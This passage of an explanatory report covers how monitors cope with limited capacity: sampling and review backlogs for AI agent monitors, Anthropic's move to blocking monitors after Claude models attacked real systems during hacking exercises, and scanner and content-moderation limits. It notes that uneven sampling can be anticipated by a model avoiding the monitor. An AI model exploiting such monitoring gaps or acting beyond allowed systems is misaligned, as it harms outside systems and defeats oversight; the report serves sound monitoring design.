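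The drawback is that the monitor would never check anything in the other group. If the rule is wrong about some kind of action there, no evidence of the error will appear. The operator can reduce this risk by using 900 checks on the risky group and 100 on a random selection of the rest. The monitor would then cover 8.1 harmful actions a day instead of 9. The 100 random checks would hardly ever find the single harmful action in the other group, but if 1% of that group became harmful, they would cover about one such action a day.

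Thezvi argues for a minimum rate of this kind. As he reads Anthropic's report, the company's monitoring skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps cannot be dangerous. He objects that no zone should be completely unmonitored, because a model could plan or try to persuade a user there, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of being checked. Unequal rates are also easier to anticipate than a single random rate, which could help a person or model trying to avoid the monitor.

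Flag counts from a risk-weighted sample need adjusting for the sampling rate before they can be compared. One flag in traffic sampled at 0.2% represents about 500 similar actions, while one flag in fully monitored traffic represents a single action. An operator who adds up the raw flags will conclude that most problems occur in the traffic that is monitored most heavily. An adjusted count based on only one or two flags is very uncertain, but it is still better than giving every flag equal weight.

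In per-session sampling, the operator picks whole sessions and the monitor reads everything in them. This is worse than sampling individual actions at finding obvious harm that recurs within a session. Suppose a session has four harmful acts and the monitor has 80% recall. Sampling 25% of actions gives a 59% chance of catching at least one of the acts. Sampling 25% of sessions gives a 25% chance, because the monitor reads either all four acts or none of them.

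The result reverses when the harm lies in a combination of acts. In the earlier example, an agent that was not allowed to make one large payment made three payments of $3,100 instead. A monitor that samples 25% of individual actions reads all three payments only 1.6% of the time, while one that samples 25% of sessions reads them all 25% of the time. Anthropic's method of sampling a request and reading the session up to that point has some of the advantages of both, since a check on the third payment also covers the first two. It takes more computation because the monitor rereads earlier text, and recall may fall as that text gets longer.

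### When flags arrive faster than people can review them

A sampling rate fixes how many checks a monitor runs, but the number of flags also depends on what the agents do. Suppose a monitor raises *a* flags a day and reviewers clear *c*. If *a* is larger than *c*, the number waiting after *t* days is

(*a* − *c*)*t*

which grows for as long as the difference lasts. With 60 flags a day and 50 reviews, 100 flags are waiting after 10 days and 1,500 after 150 days. If reviewers take the oldest first, a new flag then waits 30 days. If the operator deletes records after 30 days, reviewers will start to find that the evidence has gone before they reach it.

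Flags can wait a long time even when reviewers keep up on average, because flags come in bursts and some cases take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times, the average time from flag to finished review is 1/(*c* − *a*) days, where *c* is the number of flags the reviewer can clear per day and *a* is the average number that arrive. If the reviewer can clear 50 flags a day, the average time is a tenth of a day when 40 arrive, half a day when 48 arrive and a full day when 49 arrive. An operator who wants quick answers therefore has to leave reviewers some spare time.

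When reviewers run short, an offline monitor fails open because leaving a flag unread has the same immediate effect as not checking the action. A blocking monitor that holds actions until a person decides fails closed, and the backlog stops work. The operator may not have chosen either behavior.

Reviewing the most serious flags first is sensible, but it still leaves more flags than reviewers can check. In the example, reviewers would never reach the 10 least serious flags each day, so their capacity would in effect set the alarm threshold. It is better to make that choice openly, by raising the threshold or reviewing a random sample of the lower-ranked flags. A random sample at least lets the operator see what it is missing. Adding a filter also shortens the queue, but it lowers recall, as Anthropic's second stage did.

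Anthropic had a backlog of this kind in spring 2026, when it was building training environments, the simulated tasks its models practice on, faster than it could vet them. People had to decide what to do about each environment that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic reports that defects began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them before a freeze on changes in April. More reviews would not have fully solved the problem, because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Pressure to clear a queue may make such mistakes more common, although Anthropic does not say whether it caused these.

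### From sampled review to blocking in evaluations

Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations, the tests it runs on models, shows the limits of reviewing a sample afterwards. In its August 31 account, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run in third parties' environments. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts later.

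In four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. A real-time monitor would have had time to intervene, but reviewers reading the finished transcripts could only discover the damage.

A small sample could also easily miss all seven runs. If Anthropic had reviewed 25% of transcripts with a recall of 80%, the formula gives a 79% chance of detecting at least one of them. At 0.2%, the chance would be about 1%. Anthropic actually found the incidents through special searches that it began after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

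Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident, which happened in January but was not discovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for closer review. Human reviewers reading 50 transcripts a week would have needed about 3,500 years to read that many. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

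Anthropic has since added a blocking monitor to its internal cybersecurity evaluations. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, the system stops the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later tested its new blocking monitors on the records of the incidents and found that they caught this behavior reliably. Because Anthropic built these monitors in response to the incidents, the result is weaker evidence that they would catch kinds of misbehavior it has not yet seen.

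Anthropic also asked outside organizations to continuously monitor its unreleased models when testing them with reduced cyber safeguards. The monitor should check each run against the systems and actions the exercise allows, and if a run goes beyond them, it should alert a person and end the exercise. Ending a run by mistake wastes some computation and delays a result, but the evaluator can usually restart it. A mistaken stop is therefore much easier to fix than an attack on somebody else's system.

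## How antivirus and mail scanners treat files they cannot finish scanning

Antivirus programs and mail filters faced capacity limits long before AI monitors did. They also check material from strangers, usually before anyone opens it, and their makers have tried nearly every response to those limits described so far.

### Why scanners need limits

To check a compressed archive such as a zip file, a scanner has to unpack it, and the contents can be far larger than the archive. Fifield's *A better zip bomb* describes a 10 MB archive that expands to 281 TB, about 28 million times its size. A scanner that read one gigabyte per second would need more than three days to finish it.

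Scanners therefore limit several things. A limit on unpacked data stops archives like Fifield's. A limit on nesting stops the scanner from opening archives within archives indefinitely, and a limit on the number of files covers archives that hold huge numbers of tiny files. A time limit catches files that are slow to scan for a reason the designers did not foresee.

ClamAV, an open-source scanner developed at Cisco, added a time limit after a narrower fix failed. On August 5, 2019, its developers released a version that recognized archives like Fifield's by their internal structure, but somebody immediately found a way around it. Sixteen days after that release, ClamAV (2019) introduced a default limit of two minutes per scan, which applies regardless of why a file is slow to scan.

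A scan time limit works only in the parts of a program that check the elapsed time. In November 2026, ClamAV (2026) extended its limit to another archive format because malformed files in that format could still tie up a scanning process.

### What "OK" means in ClamAV

ClamAV's *clamd.conf*, the manual page for the scanner's settings, lists these defaults:

| What the setting limits | Setting | Default |
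|---|---|---|
| Size of any one file | `MaxFileSize` | 100 MB |
| Total data scanned for one input | `MaxScanSize` | 400 MB |
| Levels of nesting | `MaxRecursion` | 17 |
| Files inside one container | `MaxFiles` | 10,000 |
| Time per scan | `MaxScanTime` | 2 minutes |

The 400 MB total limit covers the archive and everything inside it. If a 90 MB archive unpacks into four 90 MB files, each is under the 100 MB limit per file, but the archive and its contents total 450 MB. ClamAV would reach the 400 MB limit before it finished the fourth file.

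By default, ClamAV reports a file that exceeds a size limit as clean. The user guide page *Scanning* mentions in a list of options that files over the maximum size are "skipped and assumed clean". The warning is more prominent in openSUSE, a version of Linux that includes ClamAV. *clamav-document-maxsize.patch* (Max, 2024) adds a note to openSUSE's copy of the manual explaining that scanning stops at the limit and that ClamAV marks the file "OK".

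"OK" can therefore mean that ClamAV read the whole file and found nothing, read only part of it, or skipped it. ClamAV's *clamscan* also lists no exit code, the number other programs use to check the result, for an unfinished scan. It lists codes only for no virus, a virus and errors. By default, ClamAV leaves files it marks "OK" out of its log, so it may be impossible to find out later which files it skipped.

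The result can also depend on how a program submits the file. If the program gives ClamAV the location of a 150 MB file, ClamAV skips the file and reports it as clean. If the program streams the file's contents instead, ClamAV returns an error because they exceed the stream limit, which is also 100 MB by default. An operator who tested only the second method could wrongly conclude that ClamAV always returns an error for files that are too large.

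An optional setting, `AlertExceedsMax`, makes ClamAV report these files. The manual page lists file size, total data and nesting as the limits that trigger the alert. In *Alarm for big files*, a reply to a user, ClamAV developer Snyder (2025) adds that exceeding the time limit and some other limits also triggers it.

ClamAV reports this alert in the same form as a virus, with a name that begins "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded" and the word "FOUND", so a program that doesn't check the name will treat a large file as infected. This has happened to documents that staff upload to GOV.UK, the British government's website. According to its developer guide *Local virus scanning with ClamAV*, last updated in January 2025, the software records an over-limit document as infected, and anyone who tries to open it gets the reply "not found". Developers often learn of the problem from a support request.

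The usual fix is to raise the limits. The guide's example allows five times the default amount of data and 35,000 files inside one PDF, which ClamAV treats as a container much like an archive. This roughly matches Saltzer and Schroeder's prediction that when a system refuses by default, somebody complains and the operator corrects the mistake. But a person who sees "not found" has no hint that the document is too big, and each increase lets a malicious archive use more of the scanner's time.

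ClamAV also has limits for particular file types, so its general size limit of 100 MB is not enough to establish what it has scanned. The effects of these limits vary. ClamAV does not scan a web page that is still over 8 MB after being converted to a standard form. It scans only the first 50 partitions of a disk image. For files over 40 MB, it skips the search for embedded Windows programs but still does its other checks.

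### Why email can wait

A mail server has an option that a scanner on a single computer lacks, which is to ask the sender to try again. Postfix, a widely used mail server, can pass each incoming message to outside filters before it accepts the message. If a filter fails, Postfix can do one of four things:

- Accept the message as if the filter did not exist, which is failing open.
- Reject the message permanently, which is failing closed.
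- Return a temporary error, so that the sending server tries again later. This is the default.
- Quarantine the message, which means accepting it but holding it in a separate queue instead of delivering it.

Deferral, the third option, works because the sending server keeps the message until another server accepts it. So a scanner can restart without any mail being lost or delivered unchecked, and the receiving server does not have to store the deferred messages.

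The main cost is delay. A login code may expire before it arrives, and if the filter stays down for long enough, sending servers will give up and return the messages. The delays also continue after the filter recovers, because the deferred mail arrives on top of the normal traffic. Suppose *m* messages arrive per hour, the filter can check *c* per hour, and it is down for *H* hours. The backlog then takes

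*Hm* / (*c* − *m*)

hours to clear. With 1,000 messages an hour, a capacity of 1,500 and a three-hour outage, that is six hours. Real senders retry at different intervals, so the formula is only approximate.

Quarantine avoids repeated delivery attempts, but it makes the receiving side responsible for the message. The sending server has confirmation that the message was accepted, so it will not retry. If nobody checks the quarantine queue, the message is effectively lost, and neither the sender nor the recipient knows.

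Waiting longer for the filter is not a safe alternative. Postfix allows 30 seconds for a connection and 300 seconds for the filter to examine a message's contents. If the operator raises these limits too far, the sending server may hang up before it gets an answer and send the message again, and recipients can end up with several copies, according to the Postfix documentation.

By default, ClamAV's own mail filter defers a message if the scanner is unavailable, times out or returns an unknown reply, but it leaves messages over 100 MB unscanned. Deferring those messages would not help because they would still be over the limit on the next attempt.

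For the same reason, the filter's size limit must not be higher than the scanner's. If the filter accepted messages up to 150 MB and the scanner only 100 MB, a 120 MB message would produce an error, and the filter would keep deferring it until the sender gave up. ClamAV recommends matching the scanner's limit to the largest attachment the mail server accepts. The server then refuses oversized mail immediately, with a clear reason, before it reaches the scanner. Small archives that expand when unpacked still need the other limits.

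ClamAV's mail filter should wait somewhat longer than the scanner's time limit. Both limits are 120 seconds by default, so a very slow message could be handled in two ways. If the filter times out first, it defers the message. If the scanner finishes first, the filter acts on the scanner's result. With a longer wait and the limit alert on, the scanner would have time to report an unfinished scan, and the filter would quarantine the message, as it does by default with anything the scanner reports as a virus.

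Postfix 3.0 and later let the operator choose a different response for each filter. In Postfix's example, if connecting to a "non-critical" filter takes more than 10 seconds, Postfix accepts the mail without it. Postfix can still defer mail when a virus scanner on the same server is unavailable. Other companies' products may also change the default. Danami's *Milter Settings* describes a mail-filtering product that sets Postfix to accept messages when the filter is down, although an operator who had read only Postfix's documentation would expect those messages to wait.

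### Labels and warnings in cloud storage

Cloud storage services usually keep a file they cannot scan and label it or warn people about it. Google Drive scans files only up to 100 MB. Google tells users that if a scan fails, they might see a message and should be careful when opening the file.

A warning that a file was not scanned leaves the decision to a recipient who has little information to base it on. In *Is there a way to scan a large Google Drive PDF file*, a user on Apple's support forum described sharing a PDF that was too large for Drive to scan. Recipients could get it only by clicking "Download anyway", and the user could not find a reliable way for Mac owners to check it first. A warning that appears on every large file also doesn't help recipients tell which ones are dangerous.

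Microsoft Defender for Storage, which scans files that companies keep in Microsoft's cloud, gives programs more information by labeling files "No threats found", "Malicious", "Error" or "Not scanned". *Defender for Storage* (Vela, 2025) lists more detailed messages that distinguish failed scans from scans that never took place. A file over 50 GB gets "Not scanned", with the size limit as the reason, while a file that exceeds the time limit gets "Scan failed". Microsoft sets the time limit between 30 minutes and 3 hours, depending on the file's size and structure.

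The reason a scan failed affects what to do next. Microsoft's *Understanding malware scanning results*, an older guide from when the size limit was 2 GB, describes timeouts and internal errors as temporary. It advises handling an archive that is nested too deeply with care, because people use nesting to hide malware. A program that received only "Error" could not determine whether to scan the file again or treat it as suspicious.

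Amazon's GuardDuty, a similar service, keeps separate records of whether a scan finished and what it found. According to AWS's *Monitoring S3 object scans in Malware Protection for S3*, a file over one of GuardDuty's limits has the status "Skipped" and the result `UNSUPPORTED`. The notice gives the reason, such as too many files, too much unpacked data or an extremely high compression ratio. GuardDuty would therefore label an archive like Fifield's with the reason it was skipped, whereas ClamAV by default reports "OK" for a file over its size limits.

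Defender's scan labels protect people only if something acts on them. Applications can read a file while Defender is still scanning it, unless the operator adds a rule that blocks access to unscanned files. The safest rule allows access only to files labeled "No threats found". A rule that blocks "Malicious" and "Not scanned" would let through files with no label, and Microsoft's older guide warns that some files over the size or throughput limits get no result. Microsoft also advises against relying on the labels alone for security, because anyone with permission to edit them can change the result.

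Some storage systems let oversized files through unscanned even when the operator has asked for strict checking. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size* explains that ONTAP, the company's storage software, delivers files over the maximum size (2 GB by default) to users unscanned, whatever the `scan-mandatory` setting is. An operator could easily assume from the setting's name that every file gets scanned.

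### When the traffic is too heavy

A scanner can also receive more files than it can process. Microsoft Defender for Storage handles up to 50 GB of uploads per minute for each storage account. It queues files during short bursts, but if uploads stay above that rate, some files may go unscanned.

Defender also limits how much it scans each month, to control costs. The default limit is 10,000 GB per storage account, and once an account reaches it, Defender stops scanning new uploads until the next month. At 50 GB per minute, an account would reach the limit in 200 minutes. A budget limit like this is fail-open and can leave uploads unscanned for weeks, whereas an overload may end in minutes. The operator therefore needs an alert well before the account reaches the limit.

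A network intrusion-prevention device sits on a network connection and inspects traffic before passing it on. It can't hold traffic for as long as a mail scanner can hold messages, so if more arrives than it can inspect, it has to drop some or let some through uninspected. Computers normally resend dropped data, so dropping traffic only slows the connection during a short overload but breaks it during a long one.

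Operators often let traffic through an overloaded network device because everyone's traffic depends on it. A mail scanner's size limit may affect well under 1% of harmless messages, but an overload can affect most of the harmless traffic through a network device, so failing closed could cut off a whole office. The case for failing open is weaker when the device protects a system that holds sensitive data, because an interruption may do less harm than a break-in. Attackers can also overload a device deliberately, so one that fails open may let traffic through just when someone is attacking the network.

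### What carries over to AI monitors

Like GuardDuty, an AI monitor should record status, result and reason separately: whether it finished the check, what it found and, if it did not finish, why. Google's Model Armor already reports skipped checks in a similar way. The program that receives the result can then retry after an overload, split an input that is too long, and avoid calling an input harmful just because it was large, as GOV.UK's software does.

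Limits by content type are also useful. ClamAV's content types differ mainly in how much work they take to scan, but an AI monitor can also detect harm better in some types than in others. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that recall fell somewhat more in long chatbot conversations than in long program code. An operator could set a separate limit for each type if the program can identify the type reliably.

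Quarantine works for anything that can wait and has no effect until somebody releases it, such as a document that a user uploads to a chatbot or an email that an agent has written but not yet sent. Microsoft recommends scanning files before splitting them or after putting them back together, because Defender may classify the last part of a split file as harmless when it scans that part without the rest. AI monitors that scan an input in chunks have the same weakness when the harm depends on several distant parts of the input.

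Checking again later is less useful for an AI agent's actions than for files. A company can use Defender to rescan stored files at any time, for instance after Microsoft has added new malware to its definitions. A late scan still prevents damage from an infected file, provided no person or program opens the file before the scan finishes. But once an agent has run an irreversible command, a later check can't prevent the damage.

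Deferral is also riskier for an agent's actions than for email, because a delayed message keeps the same contents but a delayed command can have different effects. Deleting a directory may be harmless when the agent proposes it but harmful three hours later if somebody has saved new work there. The monitor therefore has to judge a delayed command against the current state of the system, and the agent may need to reconsider whether the command still makes sense.

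A finished scan also means something different for antivirus software than for an AI monitor. Much antivirus scanning looks for known patterns, and a pattern that matches in a 1 MB file will generally match in a 90 MB one if the scanner reads that far. Antivirus software still misses malware it does not recognize, but seldom because of the file's size. An AI monitor's recall does depend on input length, so it should also return "not scanned" for inputs beyond its usable limit.

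## How content platforms act when moderation capacity runs out

Social media companies check far more material than a mail server does, and people expect their posts to appear at once. Platforms therefore usually use a publish-first default, in which a post goes up immediately and human or automated moderators review it later, if at all. The alternative is hold-first, in which nobody else sees a post until a moderator approves it. When moderators cannot keep up, publish-first fails open because unreviewed posts stay visible, while hold-first fails closed because they stay hidden.

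### Why most posts go up first

Platforms publish posts before reviewing them mainly because of volume. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers in 2019. If that many people had to approve even 100 billion posts a quarter, each would have to judge about 100,000 per working day, or three or four every second. Meta removed less than 1% of the content, so holding every post for review would also delay at least 99 acceptable posts for each one it stopped.

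Platforms do check some content before publishing it. Facebook's matching software compares uploads with material the company has already banned and can block copies before anyone sees them. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that Meta reviews every advertisement when the advertiser orders it, mostly with automated tools. An advertisement can usually wait longer than a reply in a conversation. On smaller sites, software such as WordPress can hold a newcomer's comments until the owner has approved one, which is practical for a site with about ten newcomers a day.

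EU law mostly favors publishing posts before reviewing them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about if it acts promptly once it learns of them. Facebook's median time to act on a notice of illegal content was 9.2 hours in the first half of 2025, and people reviewed all of these notices. Some other countries require Meta, Facebook's owner, to restrict content automatically and on a large scale. Meta's worldwide count of legal restrictions fell from 84.6 million to 35 million in half a year, mainly because of fewer automated blocks in Indonesia.

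Supporters of free expression worry that hold-first lets whoever controls the queue limit what people can say, even just by working slowly. Publish-first can also help safety, since viewers who see someone in danger can report it. But a report comes too late for people who have already seen the post, and some harm, such as the release of a home address, is hard to undo. Hold-first can prevent that harm. It can also protect speech, because people who expect abuse may stop posting, and a platform that blocks a post before it appears has less reason to punish its author.

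### The Christchurch attack

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook removed the video, it had about 4,000 views.

Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* explains why Facebook's automated systems did not flag the video of the attack. The company had few examples to train on because such events are rare, and the footage resembled video games. If the systems flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers could miss the real emergencies. The number of reviewers therefore limited how sensitive the automated check could be.

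Facebook accelerated its review of any report about a live video, but once a video had ended, it accelerated only reports of suicide made soon afterward. The first report came after the video had ended and gave a different reason, so it did not qualify. A priority rule that relies on the reporter choosing the right category can therefore fail even when reviewers are available.

Copies then spread much faster than the original had. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reported that Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours, or 17 a second on average. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload and removed the other 300,000 or so after they were posted. Neither figure includes copies that Facebook never found, so blocking four-fifths of the removed copies at upload does not mean that recall was 80%.

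Matching software works best on copies that closely resemble the original. People cropped the video, filmed it on other screens and re-edited it, some of them deliberately to avoid detection. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well, which could identify copies whose picture had changed too much for visual matching.

YouTube faced a similar surge in uploads and changed its default during the crisis. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, which reprints a Washington Post interview with YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, reports that new copies of the shooting video appeared as often as once a second. Normally, software flagged a video and a person decided whether to remove it. At that rate, if each decision took one minute, YouTube would have needed 60 people working without a break on these videos alone, and copies would have stayed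 online while they waited for review.

Mohan and other executives let the software remove flagged videos without human review, which switched YouTube from fail-open to fail-closed for those videos. Mohan acknowledged that the software also deleted many acceptable videos, whose publishers could appeal. YouTube did not disclose how many videos it removed, so outsiders cannot tell how many mistakes it accepted to act faster.

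YouTube also switched off the tool for finding recent uploads. This made all new videos harder to find, including harmless ones, but it limited access to new copies without requiring a decision about any of them. YouTube planned to keep both measures until the crisis subsided. An operator that prepares such measures in advance should also decide under what conditions to end them, since they can easily stay in place longer than needed.

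### Whether to delay live video

After the Christchurch attack, some people proposed a television-style broadcast delay. Rosen objected that Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, too many for a delay to help. A delay is useful only if a person or a program checks the video before it goes out, and Facebook's software had already failed to flag this one. Rosen also argued that a delay would postpone viewers' reports and any call to emergency services. That is a good argument in general, but nobody reported the Christchurch video while it was live.

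In CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook Won’t Delay Livestreams After New Zealand Massacre*, Facebook's chief executive conceded that delaying livestreams "might" have reduced the number of views of the massacre. He objected that a delay would prevent people from using live video to talk to each other. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, also warned that authoritarian governments could demand that platforms use the delay to block dissent.

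Facebook instead restricted who could broadcast. Good Morning America reported in May 2019 that users would lose access to Live for a set period, such as 30 days, the first time they broke one of Facebook's most serious rules. This avoids delaying everyone else's broadcasts, but it can't stop someone whose first serious offense is the attack.

### The reviewer shortage of 2020

The Christchurch attack suddenly increased the demand for review, whereas the COVID-19 pandemic reduced the number of available reviewers. In March 2020 Facebook sent its content reviewers home, and YouTube also lost much of its human review capacity. The two companies' figures for the following quarter show the effects of a similar shortage on different kinds of content and under different company choices.

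YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that, with fewer reviewers available, the company let software remove more videos without human review rather than remove only what the remaining reviewers could check. YouTube accepted that this would also delete more videos that didn't break its rules. It tolerated the most mistakes in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

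Facebook also relied more on automation, but its automation could not replace human reviewers for all content. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that the company depended heavily on people to review content about suicide and child exploitation. With fewer reviewers, the company acted on less suicide and self-injury content on Facebook and Instagram, and on less child exploitation content on Instagram.

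The table combines YouTube's own reinstatement rates with figures from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| Measure | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
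| YouTube: videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: share of appeals that led to reinstatement | 25% | 50% |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Instagram: action on child nudity and exploitation | 1 million | 479,400 |

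YouTube reinstated roughly 160,000 videos in the second quarter, about four times as many as in the first. Reinstatements rose from about 0.7% to 1.4% of removals. The true error rate was probably higher, since uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that its software wrongly flagged. If the software deleted even a tenth of that number without review, appeals would have recovered only some of those videos.

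Some of those losses can matter to people other than the uploader. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses, reported in the years before the pandemic that YouTube's automated tools had removed more than 100,000 of its videos, according to Just Security. Footage of an atrocity can look the same whether somebody posts it to celebrate the violence or to document it, so software that removes such footage to protect viewers can also destroy evidence.

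YouTube reduced the harm from its mistakes by putting extra staff on appeals and generally not issuing strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, when no person had reviewed the video. An operator that fails closed during a shortage can similarly block an input without punishing the person who sent it.

On Facebook and Instagram, the shortage of reviewers mainly reduced action where software could not replace their judgment. Action on suicide content on Instagram fell 79%, which is hard to explain by ordinary variation, especially as the count had been rising. The cause of Facebook's drop is less clear. According to Gizmodo, its count had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million in the previous quarter, mostly before the reviewers went home, so other causes affected it too.

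This was a natural experiment without a control group. The pandemic changed what people posted, and Facebook was improving its software at the same time. Rosen attributed the rise in action on hate speech partly to automated detection in more languages, so the shortage cannot explain all of it. A fall in removals can also mean there was less to remove. Facebook estimated that suicide content made up less than 0.05% of views, but the true share could have doubled and still been below that limit.

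The shortage also made mistakes harder to measure. Facebook could not always offer appeals, and it could not calculate what share of views went to adult nudity or to violent content. The low number of appeals therefore does not show that Facebook made few mistakes in its 22.5 million actions on hate speech. Operators of AI monitors should expect the same problem if the people who handle urgent flags also label the samples used to measure accuracy, because urgent work will tend to displace labeling when measurement is most needed.

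By the third quarter of 2020, some of Facebook's enforcement figures were returning to earlier levels, but its reviewers were still short of time. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) describes assigning them first to the most sensitive content, including suicide and child nudity, where software had been least able to work without people.

### Which posts get checked first

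Meta has since described a more general way to rank posts for human review. Software considers how severe a violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta does not publish a formula, but a simple version would be

priority = probability of a violation × severity × expected further views

Suppose two posts would be equally harmful if they broke a rule. One has a 90% chance of breaking it and will probably get another 100 views, while the other has a 5% chance and will probably get another 100,000. The first scores 90 and the second 5,000, so reviewers would start with the second even though it is probably harmless.

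Ranking reports by audience size helps prevent the most exposure, but it can push serious harm with a small audience to the bottom of the queue, such as a threat that may need only one reader to do damage. The Christchurch broadcast had fewer than 200 views, so a queue that gave great weight to audience size would have ranked it low. Reports on live video therefore need their own rule. After the attack, Facebook began reconsidering which reports on recently ended videos should also get fast review.

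Facebook also limits how quickly an account can post or take other actions. Meta uses these rate limits mainly against bots, but they also reduce the number of checks that one account can trigger, whatever it posts. They are particularly useful for new accounts, which have no history to help a platform decide whether to trust them. Ordinary users rarely notice a well-chosen limit, though it may hinder someone with an urgent reason to post often.

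### Meta's narrower automated checks

In January 2025 Meta moved further toward publish-first for less serious violations. It continued to search automatically for the most serious and illegal content but began waiting for a user's report before acting on the rest. It also promised more staff for appeals. No sudden shortage forced the change, which Meta made to reduce wrongful removals and allow more speech.

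By Meta's count, mistakes in the United States fell by roughly 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta did not explain how it calculated this. Spam removals also halved, from 730 million to 366 million, and a company that removes less will usually make fewer wrongful removals even if its accuracy stays the same.

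Users also saw more violent content and harassment on Facebook in the first quarter. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, Meta attributed a further increase in violent content to "changes we made to reduce mistakes" and described additional measures to limit it. This attribution is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the timing alone, because Meta had little reason to blame its own policy if it had another explanation.

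SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that user reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because people judge posts differently and use the reporting tools inconsistently. People who share a hateful group's views are also unlikely to report its posts. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that moderation reforms can both promote free expression and protect marginalized users. It condemned Meta for also changing its rules to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Better enforcement would not reverse that change because it altered what the rules prohibit.

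Meta now publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, this was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. If there were 200 billion posts, 0.1% would be 200 million.

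Precision does not measure how much harm a platform misses, and a company could raise it by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta therefore also estimates prevalence, which is the share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

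### AI reviewers and the shrinking human reserve

Software already does most removals, but its share varies greatly with the kind of content. In the EU, it carried out 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025. Nearly half of those removals were of spam, and the automated share of the rest was 66%.

| Kind of content | Facebook removals in the EU | Share automated |
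|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,000 | 68% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |

If Meta had lost reviewers in early 2025, the most removals would therefore have been at risk in bullying and in violence and incitement, unless Meta let software act alone in those categories. The overall automated share does not show this difference between categories.

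Meta has since started shifting more moderation work from people to AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes tests in which AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI already did about half of Meta's content review.

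AI reviewers could make a sudden surge easier to handle, because a company with spare computing power can add them faster than it can train people. They may help less when the surge involves something new, as the Christchurch video did. They also tend to repeat the same mistake across many posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

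Platforms then need reviewers who can correct those mistakes. Meta said in March 2026 that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users who appealed a wrongful ban often got another AI decision. If the second system resembles the first, it may repeat the error, and the appeal adds little protection.

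Meta employees described a wider shortage to the Guardian in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes their accounts of "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and of AI that misunderstands nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

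Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the languages that account for 95% of cases. AI could then make 2.2 times as many mistakes as people in the remaining 5% and still make 13% fewer overall. An operator that replaces human reviewers therefore needs error rates for each language and type of harm.

TikTok has gone further in the same direction. Shopifreaks (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and that automated systems made 94.1% of about 104 million removals. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions in the previous six months were correct. If that rate held in the first half of 2026, TikTok's automated systems would have made more than two million wrongful removals.

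### What appeals reveal about mistakes

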